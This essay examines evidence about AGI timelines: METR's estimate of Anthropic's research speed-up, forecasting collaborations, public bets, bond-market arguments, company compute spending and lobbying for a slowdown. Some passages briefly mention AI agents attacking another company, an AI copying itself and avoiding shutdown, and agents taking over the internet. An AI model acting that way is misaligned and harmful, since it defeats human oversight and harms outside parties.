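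The answer is close enough to two for people to disagree about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that scores on the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", with a range of 1.3 to 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which wouldn't be evidence of a feedback loop.

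AI also has to be the cause of the acceleration, and METR guessed that it accounted for about 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. By that estimate, Anthropic was still short of its threshold in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew the opposite conclusion from her colleagues' findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

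Anthropic told the public in August that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might well have crossed the threshold. The test can't settle much when the threshold is so close to the measured value, and it would help if Anthropic stated which calculation decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

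Staff opinions are even less useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company might move only about twice as fast. If AI does half the work 12 times as quickly and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes 54% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8.

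The finding counted against some forecasts. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it might overstate the real improvement.

Ramez Naam supports that objection with data OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI agents succeed at their researchers' actual tasks. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after a generous adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. If the benchmark estimates are 33 times too long, agents need five more doublings to reach any given task length in real work. At four months each, that would postpone the working-year milestone from October 2028 to the middle of 2030.

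So a large gap alone doesn't rule out an early date. Naam's argument depends on the gap also growing, and he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied. OpenAI's figures show faster progress at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents have improved at harder work but remain unreliable at easy work. Reliability probably matters more for replacing a researcher.

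Success rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A company that gave its agents more monitoring work would report a higher overall rate even if its AI hadn't improved.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that leaves staff, data and other spending as possible causes. Outsiders can't decide between them because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating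 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

That is a real reason for secrecy, but it lets companies control the indicator that is supposed to measure them. Evaluators get access when a company invites them. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR said this had not changed its conclusions. Companies could publish their chosen measure, its baseline and its pass mark a year ahead without revealing any technical method, and an evaluator could then confirm the result.

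### Tests agreed by opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk with 22 people and published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Their job was to find questions that could be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring these estimates closer together.

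One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

Five per cent is a small result for so much effort, but the groups also disagreed widely about what would follow. A sceptic can accept that an AI might copy itself in 2029 and still think that people would contain it for the rest of the century. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, and evidence on the speed of progress might have moved the sceptics more than evidence of one dangerous ability. The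 study asked about catastrophe, though, so its 5% doesn't apply directly to AGI dates.

The best-known critics of *AI 2027* are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. In a similar effort, the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. They agreed that AI would probably saturate most existing benchmarks soon but might keep failing at mundane tasks, and that strong AGI might not exist this decade. They also agreed that if strong AGI did arrive soon, it would not be a normal technology.

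The statement is useful mainly because it rules out some tests. Both sides expected benchmarks to saturate, so neither can cite a high score as evidence that it was right. That includes the scores behind much of the excitement over GPT-6 Astra. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's open-ended tasks, wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, and wanted much more work of that kind.

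Kokotajlo and Lifland have since given sceptics a better claim to test. Their group forecasts a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Suppose the group's figure is 50% and a sceptic's is 1%. If such AI arrives in time, the odds that the group is right rather than the sceptic rise 50-fold. If it doesn't, the odds in the sceptic's favour about double, which is a bigger change than a year without AGI usually provides. The two sides still need to agree on who decides whether AI "can" do all that work.

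### Bets

A bet requires people to write down terms and risk losing something. The stakes also set a break-even probability, and a bettor who cares only about the money should accept only if she thinks her chance of winning is higher than that.

| Bet | Stakes | Deadline | Break-even chance of the AI event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil says a computer will pass a demanding Turing test; Mitchell Kapor says none will | $10,000 each | 2029 | 50% |
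| Miles Brundage says AI will do at least eight of ten listed tasks; Gary Marcus says it won't | Brundage $20,000, Marcus $2,000 | End of 2027 | 91% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky says hostile AI will end the world; Bryan Caplan says it won't | Caplan paid $100 in 2017; Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives | 1 January 2030 | About 35% |

The tasks in Brundage and Marcus's bet include understanding a new film, writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Brundage gave Marcus ten-to-one odds, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 91% confident. The loser pays a charity that the winner chooses, which makes losing somewhat less painful. The two men decide the result themselves, which is risky for tasks that depend on taste.

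Caplan, an economist, paid Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, $100 in advance, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. Yudkowsky owes him $200 if the world survives to 2030, and joked that he was trying to use Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets to keep the world going until then. If Caplan could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030. Since 65% of $200 is about $129, he can expect to come out ahead if he thinks the world has more than a 65% chance of surviving. But $100 is too little to reveal much about either man's beliefs.

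People also choose which bets to accept. In 2024, Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $1 million against Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, but Musk didn't accept. He may not have been confident, or he may just have had no interest in the sum. Bets that are accepted can take years to settle. Timothy B. Lee bet his friend Ryan Avent about the future of self-driving cars in 2010 and didn't win until March 2026.

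### Interest rates

Richard Hanania, a commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who share his view prefer market indicators, while those who expect abundance or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. One attraction of markets is that pension funds and banks put far more money behind their expectations than Brundage or Caplan did.

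In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued from interest rates that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in future, or dead, have less reason to save now, so lenders would demand higher interest. Share prices are harder to read, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

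In a simple version of their model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1, nobody expects extinction and consumption grows 2% a year. The real rate is then 3%. Now suppose everyone is sure that AGI will arrive in ten years and raise growth to 10%. The rate would be 3% for ten years and 11% afterwards, so a 30-year bond should yield an average of about 8.3%. In 2025 the 30-year US government bonds that protect investors against inflation yielded roughly 2.5%. Investors plainly weren't sure of anything like that.

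The argument is much weaker against someone who thinks AGI is merely quite possible. If investors give the same scenario a 25% chance, the model implies a yield of about 3.7%, lower than the 4.3% given by a simple average of the two yields. This is because a fixed payment is worth more to people in the future without AGI, where they are poorer, so that future has more influence on the bond's price. Going from no chance of AGI to a 25% chance would raise the yield by about 0.7 percentage points. That change would be easy to miss, since yields on these bonds rose by more than two points between the end of 2021 and late 2023, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation.

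*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, reduced this problem by studying US bond yields over short periods around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. A feedback loop towards explosive growth should have pushed yields up whenever a release impressed investors. Instead, long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, this means investors either expected less growth than before or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely.

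The fall in yields doesn't necessarily mean investors think AGI is far away. Prices respond only to surprises, so yields could fall after an excellent model if traders had expected a better one. There are also few major releases in two years, and other economic news arrives in the weeks after each of them. Still, the fall counts against the claim that bond markets have been pricing in AGI.

Halperin and his co-authors respond to doubts about what markets know by arguing that anyone who thinks AGI is near and interest rates are too low could borrow cheaply now or bet on falling bond prices. However, a trader who is right that AGI will arrive in 2035 could still run out of money in 2029. Someone who expects AGI to cause human extinction has even less to gain, because she would have only a few years to spend her winnings. Investors with enough money to move the bond market may not believe that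 AGI is near, or may never have thought about it. In that case, bond prices would show that few of these investors expect AGI soon, but wouldn't show that the forecast is wrong.

The model also assumes that the people who buy bonds will share in the growth. If AGI's profits went to a few shareholders and most people feared losing their jobs, those people might save more, which could lower interest rates. A system might also meet OpenAI's or Metaculus's definition of AGI years before it changed the growth rate. Low interest rates are decent evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive economic growth soon, but they are consistent with AGI arriving in 2029 and being adopted slowly.

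## How do timeline claims shape company roadmaps and spending?

A few AI companies have signed contracts that they will struggle to pay for unless AI keeps improving quickly, although bond investors as a group don't seem to expect AGI soon. A timeline forecast can lead to such a contract. For example, a company that expects AI to do its research by 2028 sets goals for the years before, works out how much computing power those goals require, and orders data centres early because they take years to build. It then needs revenue or new funding to arrive roughly on its original schedule.

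In late October 2025, OpenAI was unusually explicit about how its spending depends on what it expects from future AI. Altman said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He also said OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over the years. He was comfortable with that commitment because he expected the models' abilities and the company's revenue to grow. He said he would like a factory that could add a gigawatt every week, but that this would require more confidence in future models, revenue and financing.

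### The automated research intern

Altman called the dates internal goals and wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal". Reporters made the dates sound firmer; The Information, for example, described them as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined this as AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to OpenAI's November figures, its agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without human help.

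The definition allows the system to need help, since human interns need plenty too, and the claim may well be true. But neither the definition nor Altman's original post sets a required success rate. A system that finished one in ten three-day tasks would arguably qualify, as would one that finished nine in ten.

OpenAI also measured the agents' success itself, using an AI classifier and leaving out cases with uncertain outcomes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes the company's warning that some of the later improvement may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

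The most quoted number from September, 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, is a poor measure of success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total.

When a company judges whether it has met its own milestone, the result mainly reveals large failures. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI had a 95% chance of announcing success if its system met a strict definition of an intern, and a 60% chance if it met only a loose one. An announcement would raise the odds that the system met the strict definition, rather than only the loose one, by a factor of about 1.6. Silence would lower those odds by a factor of eight. Silence will be stronger evidence than an announcement whenever a company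 can choose a generous reading of its own goal.

OpenAI also has a reason not to exaggerate, because claiming to automate AI research attracts regulators' attention. It published the figures on human help that make its claim look weaker, and said that research as a whole was probably not speeding up as much as its individual measures indicated.

### What would count in March 2028

OpenAI's 2028 goal of automating AI research has become easier to meet in some versions. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. According to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), OpenAI said in June 2026 that AI systems might be doing a considerable part of its research together with its staff by March 2028. The September announcement described an automated researcher that "can work under human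 supervision".

One system could fit all three descriptions, but doing a considerable part of the research is much easier than running whole projects. OpenAI could announce success in 2028 by meeting the easier description while many readers still expected the harder one.

A better test than a count of agent hours might be where the important ideas come from, because that is closer to what "researcher" means. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said his main idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the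 ideas they named. This evidence depends on people remembering accurately who thought of what.

The 2028 goal also depends on an unstated condition, that OpenAI judges the work safe enough to continue. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors) safely, and that it will slow or stop work whose risks it finds unacceptable. If it pauses work and has no automated researcher by the date, it could truthfully cite the pause, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it would otherwise have met the goal.

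### A contract as a bet on a date

In the autumn of 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how OpenAI, with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue, could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025). A few days later, he gave a fuller answer, saying he expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year and reach hundreds of billions by 2030 (Bort, 2025).

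OpenAI gave investors a smaller figure for its computing spending in February 2026, and reports of larger figures followed. The table draws on Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, and Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

| Date of the figure | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Commitments over eight years | Bort |
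| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Computing power by 2030 | Stan |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Computing power by 2030 | Hess |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | Stan |

The $1.4 trillion covers a longer period, so the drop after November doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half. Stan warns that the rise from $600 billion to $856 billion may also be partly a matter of definition, since the larger figure includes infrastructure. The safest comparison is the increase from $600 billion to $750 billion, which took only five months.

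To pay for this, OpenAI projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) gives the company's 2027 projection as $105 billion. If revenue then grew at a constant rate to the 2030 figure, it would rise by about 49% a year and total about $880 billion from 2026 through 2030.

If everything after 2026 happened a year late, OpenAI's revenue would be $36 billion in both 2026 and 2027 and would reach only $234 billion in 2030. Its five-year total would fall by $314 billion. In July OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash over the whole period, so a one-year delay could more than double that if its costs stayed the same. Costs would fall somewhat, because serving fewer customers takes less computing power, and suppliers might agree to postpone deliveries. Still, the delay could make OpenAI's plan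 fail even if the company is right about how much people will eventually pay for AI.

Other companies bear some of that risk. Stan explains that OpenAI's projected cash burn fell between May and July, while its computing plans grew, because partners finance much of the building. OpenAI also has time to change course. CNA reports an expected cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If the July total still holds, more than two-thirds of the burn will come in 2028 or later. By then, OpenAI should have a good idea of whether its automated researcher is coming.

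Dario Amodei has explained why he won't buy as much computing power as Anthropic would need if its revenue kept growing tenfold a year. According to Fortune (2026), two more years of that growth from about $10 billion would bring revenue to $1 trillion by the time data centres reserved now were ready. Fivefold growth would bring it to $250 billion. Amodei said that if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue and even $800 billion came in, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. The Decoder quotes him making the same point about AGI, which he calls a "country of geniuses". He said "You go bankrupt" if you plan for it to arrive in mid-2027 and it arrives in mid-2028.

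He said this in the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview in which he stood by his view that AI was advancing about as fast as he had expected. Critics could take his caution as a sign that he doesn't believe his own dates, but it is consistent with them. Suppose extra capacity loses a company *L* if it sits idle and gains it *G* if customers want it. Buying it makes sense only if the chance *P* that they will want it satisfies

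*P* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If idle capacity costs 60 cents and used capacity earns a profit of 40 cents, buying makes sense only if *P*, the chance that AGI arrives in time, is above 60%. An executive who put that chance at 50% should not buy. If running short would also cost the company customers worth another 80 cents, the threshold falls to 33%, and the same executive should buy. Altman seems to think OpenAI has more to lose from running short. CIOL, an Indian technology site, quotes his view that having too little computing power is a "more significant and more likely" risk for the company than having too much. Two executives with identical AGI forecasts could therefore sign very different contracts, so spending is a poor guide to when either of them expects AGI.

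### Belief or ordinary demand?

Showing that a timeline belief changed a decision requires some reason to think the company would have acted differently if it had the same customers but expected AGI later. Large data centre orders seldom provide one. CIOL reports that Altman argued for building early because big projects take years and OpenAI already had to limit how much its customers could use. A cloud company with no opinion about AGI could have made the same argument. Tunguz, a technology investor, lists among OpenAI's contracts a $38 billion agreement with Amazon that gave it immediate access to hundreds of thousands of chips. That agreement seems to serve existing demand as much as a distant goal.

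OpenAI's revenue targets don't show whether its plans depend on AGI. Revenue of $350 billion in 2030 would make OpenAI almost as large as Alphabet, Google's parent company, was in 2025, and Alphabet reached that size without AGI.

Anthropic's experience is the strongest evidence for ordinary demand. According to the French technology site Clubic, Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. Revenue and usage roughly tripled in three months, when the plan allowed for growth of about 1.8-fold. A company that had exactly enough capacity in January and kept to such a plan could have served about 60% of the demand in April. Anthropic needed more computing power that spring regardless of when AGI would arrive.

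AI companies' own researchers now add to the demand for computing power. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the prices customers pay. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The goal of automating research has thus created a need for computing power that would remain even if OpenAI dropped the 2028 date.

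A few decisions are harder to explain by demand. OpenAI gave up video generation to concentrate on models that it thought would lead to AGI. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats it as plausible that by 2030 AI will reach level 4 on the company's own scale, which means matching the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Because there may be so little time, the paper concentrates on safety measures that engineers could quickly add to current training methods. Customers weren't asking for these measures, and a research group confident that it had until 2050 could have worked more on entirely new methods. The paper gives no probability for 2030, but by the formula above, even a small chance justifies the work if being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

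Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta should build computing capacity early to be ready if superintelligence came soon. If it came later, he said, Meta could use the extra capacity for its existing business or build more slowly for a while. The company then planned capital spending of $115–135 billion for 2026, up from about $72 billion in 2025. This is fairly good evidence that a possible early arrival affected the timing of Meta's spending, since Zuckerberg gave it as a reason and said what Meta would do otherwise.

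In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. A company that ordered computing capacity only because it expected superintelligence soon should respond by ordering less. Meta has less reason to cut back, because better AI also helps it sell advertising, so we couldn't infer from continued heavy spending whether Zuckerberg still expects superintelligence soon. OpenAI has no comparable business that could use its surplus capacity, so the same disappointment would hurt it more.

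### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Forecasts can also affect how soon AGI arrives, because people act on them. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the US chip industry then built its shared technology roadmaps around the trend. Moore said the trend became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with it.

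The roadmap helped because no company could make a new generation of chips alone. Each generation needed new printing machines, materials and design software at about the same time, and a supplier that was ready two years before the others would lose money. A shared date made investing safer for each supplier. AI developers depend on chipmakers, power companies and builders in a similar way, and they could all coordinate around a widely believed AGI date too.

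Belief alone could not sustain Moore's law, however. Progress slowed in the 2010s as transistors approached the size at which physics made them hard to shrink, even though the whole industry wanted the trend to continue. Moore's law was also easier to coordinate around than AGI is, because engineers could count transistors and knew roughly what the next step required.

How much forecasts can change when AGI arrives depends on what AGI requires. If it requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as companies have now, and effective compute grows fivefold a year, AGI is 5.7 years away. If early forecasts attract enough money to raise growth to sevenfold, it is 4.7 years away. But if AGI requires an idea that nobody has had, extra data centres may hardly help. An early forecast could even delay AGI by encouraging companies to build too much too soon, because investors who lost money would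 be slow to fund a second attempt. The consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that AI companies would need about $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to cover their computing costs and would fall $800 billion short, as Quartz reported.

Spending and forecasts can also reinforce each other. Sarma and colleagues count investment among the more informative signals because investors risk their own money. But models like Cotra's use the growth of computing power to predict AGI, and part of that growth comes from spending by executives who have read such predictions. Someone who cites both forecasts and spending as evidence of early AGI may therefore be counting some evidence twice.

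### Warnings that defeat themselves

A warning can have the opposite effect. If governments restrict training because they believe a forecast of AGI by 2030, the restrictions may keep AGI from arriving by then and make the forecast look wrong. There is little evidence so far that a forecast alone has had this effect, although there were several prominent calls to slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused training that summer because its agents had attacked another company, not because of a forecast.

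Even a real restriction may slow AI less than intended. OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra models in August. In the training work it analysed, the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59% the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. OpenAI concluded that companies will naturally find other uses for restricted computing power. A company with long-term chip contracts has a strong reason to do so, because it pays for the chips whether or not it uses them.

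These effects complicate scoring. Let *f* be the published probability that AGI arrives by some date, and suppose that the true chance depends on it:

*p* = *a* + *bf*

Suppose that publishing a forecast *f* makes the true chance of AGI arriving by a given date *a* + *bf*. Here *a* is the chance if everyone ignores the forecast, and *b* measures the reaction, which is positive if the forecast attracts investment and negative if it prompts restrictions. The forecast matches the true chance only when *f* = *a* / (1 − *b*). In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that a published election prediction can in principle allow for the public's reaction and still come true. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, which is much harder to learn for AGI than for an election because there are no earlier cases to practise on.

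Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts action that lowers that chance by half a point. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the true chance falls to 30% and her expected Brier score is 0.30. If she publishes 40%, the true chance is 40% and her expected score is 0.24, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. But a government deciding whether to act needs to know the 60% figure, since that is the risk if it does nothing.

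She can avoid this by making the forecast conditional on no slowdown and leaving it unscored if one happens. But then her record would include only the warnings that everybody ignored, and nobody could use it to judge whether the ones that persuaded people had been accurate.

It is also harder to judge forecasters' skill when they can help bring about the event they predict. If OpenAI has an automated researcher in March 2028, Altman will deserve credit, but partly for hiring, spending and deciding what counts as a researcher. An outsider who gave the same date in 2025, with no money to spend on meeting it, would have given better evidence of forecasting skill.

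## How are timeline claims used in lobbying and government policy?

An official who believes AGI will arrive by 2027 might want the country to build it before China does, or might want everyone to slow down. The choice depends on whether the official thinks the main danger is a rival having AGI or anyone having it. Lobbyists usually make claims about both the timeline and the danger together.

### Short timelines as a reason for speed

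In March 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each sent the White House proposals for its coming AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work by themselves for days or weeks, could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "As soon as" gives only the earliest date, but Anthropic wrote more firmly in the same document that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Journalists who read Anthropic's website got a different forecast from officials who read the submission, because Anthropic wrote on the website that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

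OpenAI's submission to the White House was worded slightly more boldly than its blog post about it. In the submission, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American AI industry "approaches artificial general intelligence", but gave no date for AGI. In its opening argument, it said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In the blog post, published the same day, OpenAI (2025) wrote about benefiting from "AI as it advances" where the submission had "AGI".

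Both companies presented AGI as near, but they asked for nearly opposite changes to the export rules, which then sorted countries into three tiers.

| Subject | Anthropic's request | OpenAI's request |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to middle-tier countries | Consider lowering the limit of 1,700 advanced chips per order without a licence | Move countries to the top tier unless they have let chips leak to China, and drop national caps |
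| Oversight | Government capacity to test powerful models for security risks | A voluntary partnership, with relief from state AI laws |
| Energy | 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027 | A national infrastructure programme |

The case for export controls depends on the timeline more than the case for most policies does. The controls slow China's AI companies now but also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If AGI arrives in 2027, the delay comes when it matters most. If it arrives in 2045, China may have caught up by then, partly because of the controls. The case for the energy request depends much less on the date, since companies would need the power for ordinary customers anyway.

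Neither company got the change it wanted to the export rules, because the Trump administration scrapped the three tiers that May. The administration also restricted the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that Anthropic wanted controlled, and then let sales resume in July. When the Action Plan came out that month, Anthropic said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own but strict export controls were still needed. OpenAI (2025) later also welcomed the plan. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which was close to what OpenAI had wanted. Only Congress can override those laws outright, however.

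Neither company deserves much credit for these results. The plan drew more than 10,000 public comments (White House, 2025), and the administration already wanted to build faster, so it didn't need to hear an AGI date to be persuaded.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the boldest request of this kind. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI and data centre companies. The recommendation included no timeline for AGI, but a crash programme makes sense only if AGI is fairly close. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. However, the mission's purpose was to use AI for scientific discovery, and it isn't clear that the commission influenced it.

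Some people who expect AGI soon have also opposed such a programme. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that an American race for superintelligence would give China a reason to sabotage it. They accepted that the technology might be near, but disagreed with the programme's supporters about how China would respond.

### Short timelines as a reason for restraint

By the summer of 2026, people at the same companies were citing short timelines when they asked for help with slowing down. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi reported 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and a few days later Willison (2026) reported 1,324, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating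 AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The employees made a cautious request to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The phrase "could be close" is also too vague to prove wrong, which probably made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

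The companies say they need the government because they face a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. An outside authority can change this by making the slowdown apply to all.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown. His plan had three steps:

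1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. An extra year also matters more when the danger is close, since it doubles the time left if critical capabilities are one year away but adds only 10% if they are ten years away.

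The same short timeline makes legislation look too slow. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6–12 months, and few legislatures would pass a law in that time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily. He also still wanted chip controls, so that China couldn't overtake American companies while they slowed down.

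Sam Altman agreed to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI, and the two men briefed the UN Security Council later that month. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

### After the White House accord

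On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended measures similar to the first step he had proposed, and that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. He therefore got much of his first step and a small part of his third, but nothing that visibly slowed AI development. OpenAI released another Astra model on 18 November.

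Amodei then asked for a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it, and the existing measures are poor. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability. Someone would have to define that level and measure whether AI had reached it, probably with information that only the companies have. The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for research speed would then become a legal one.

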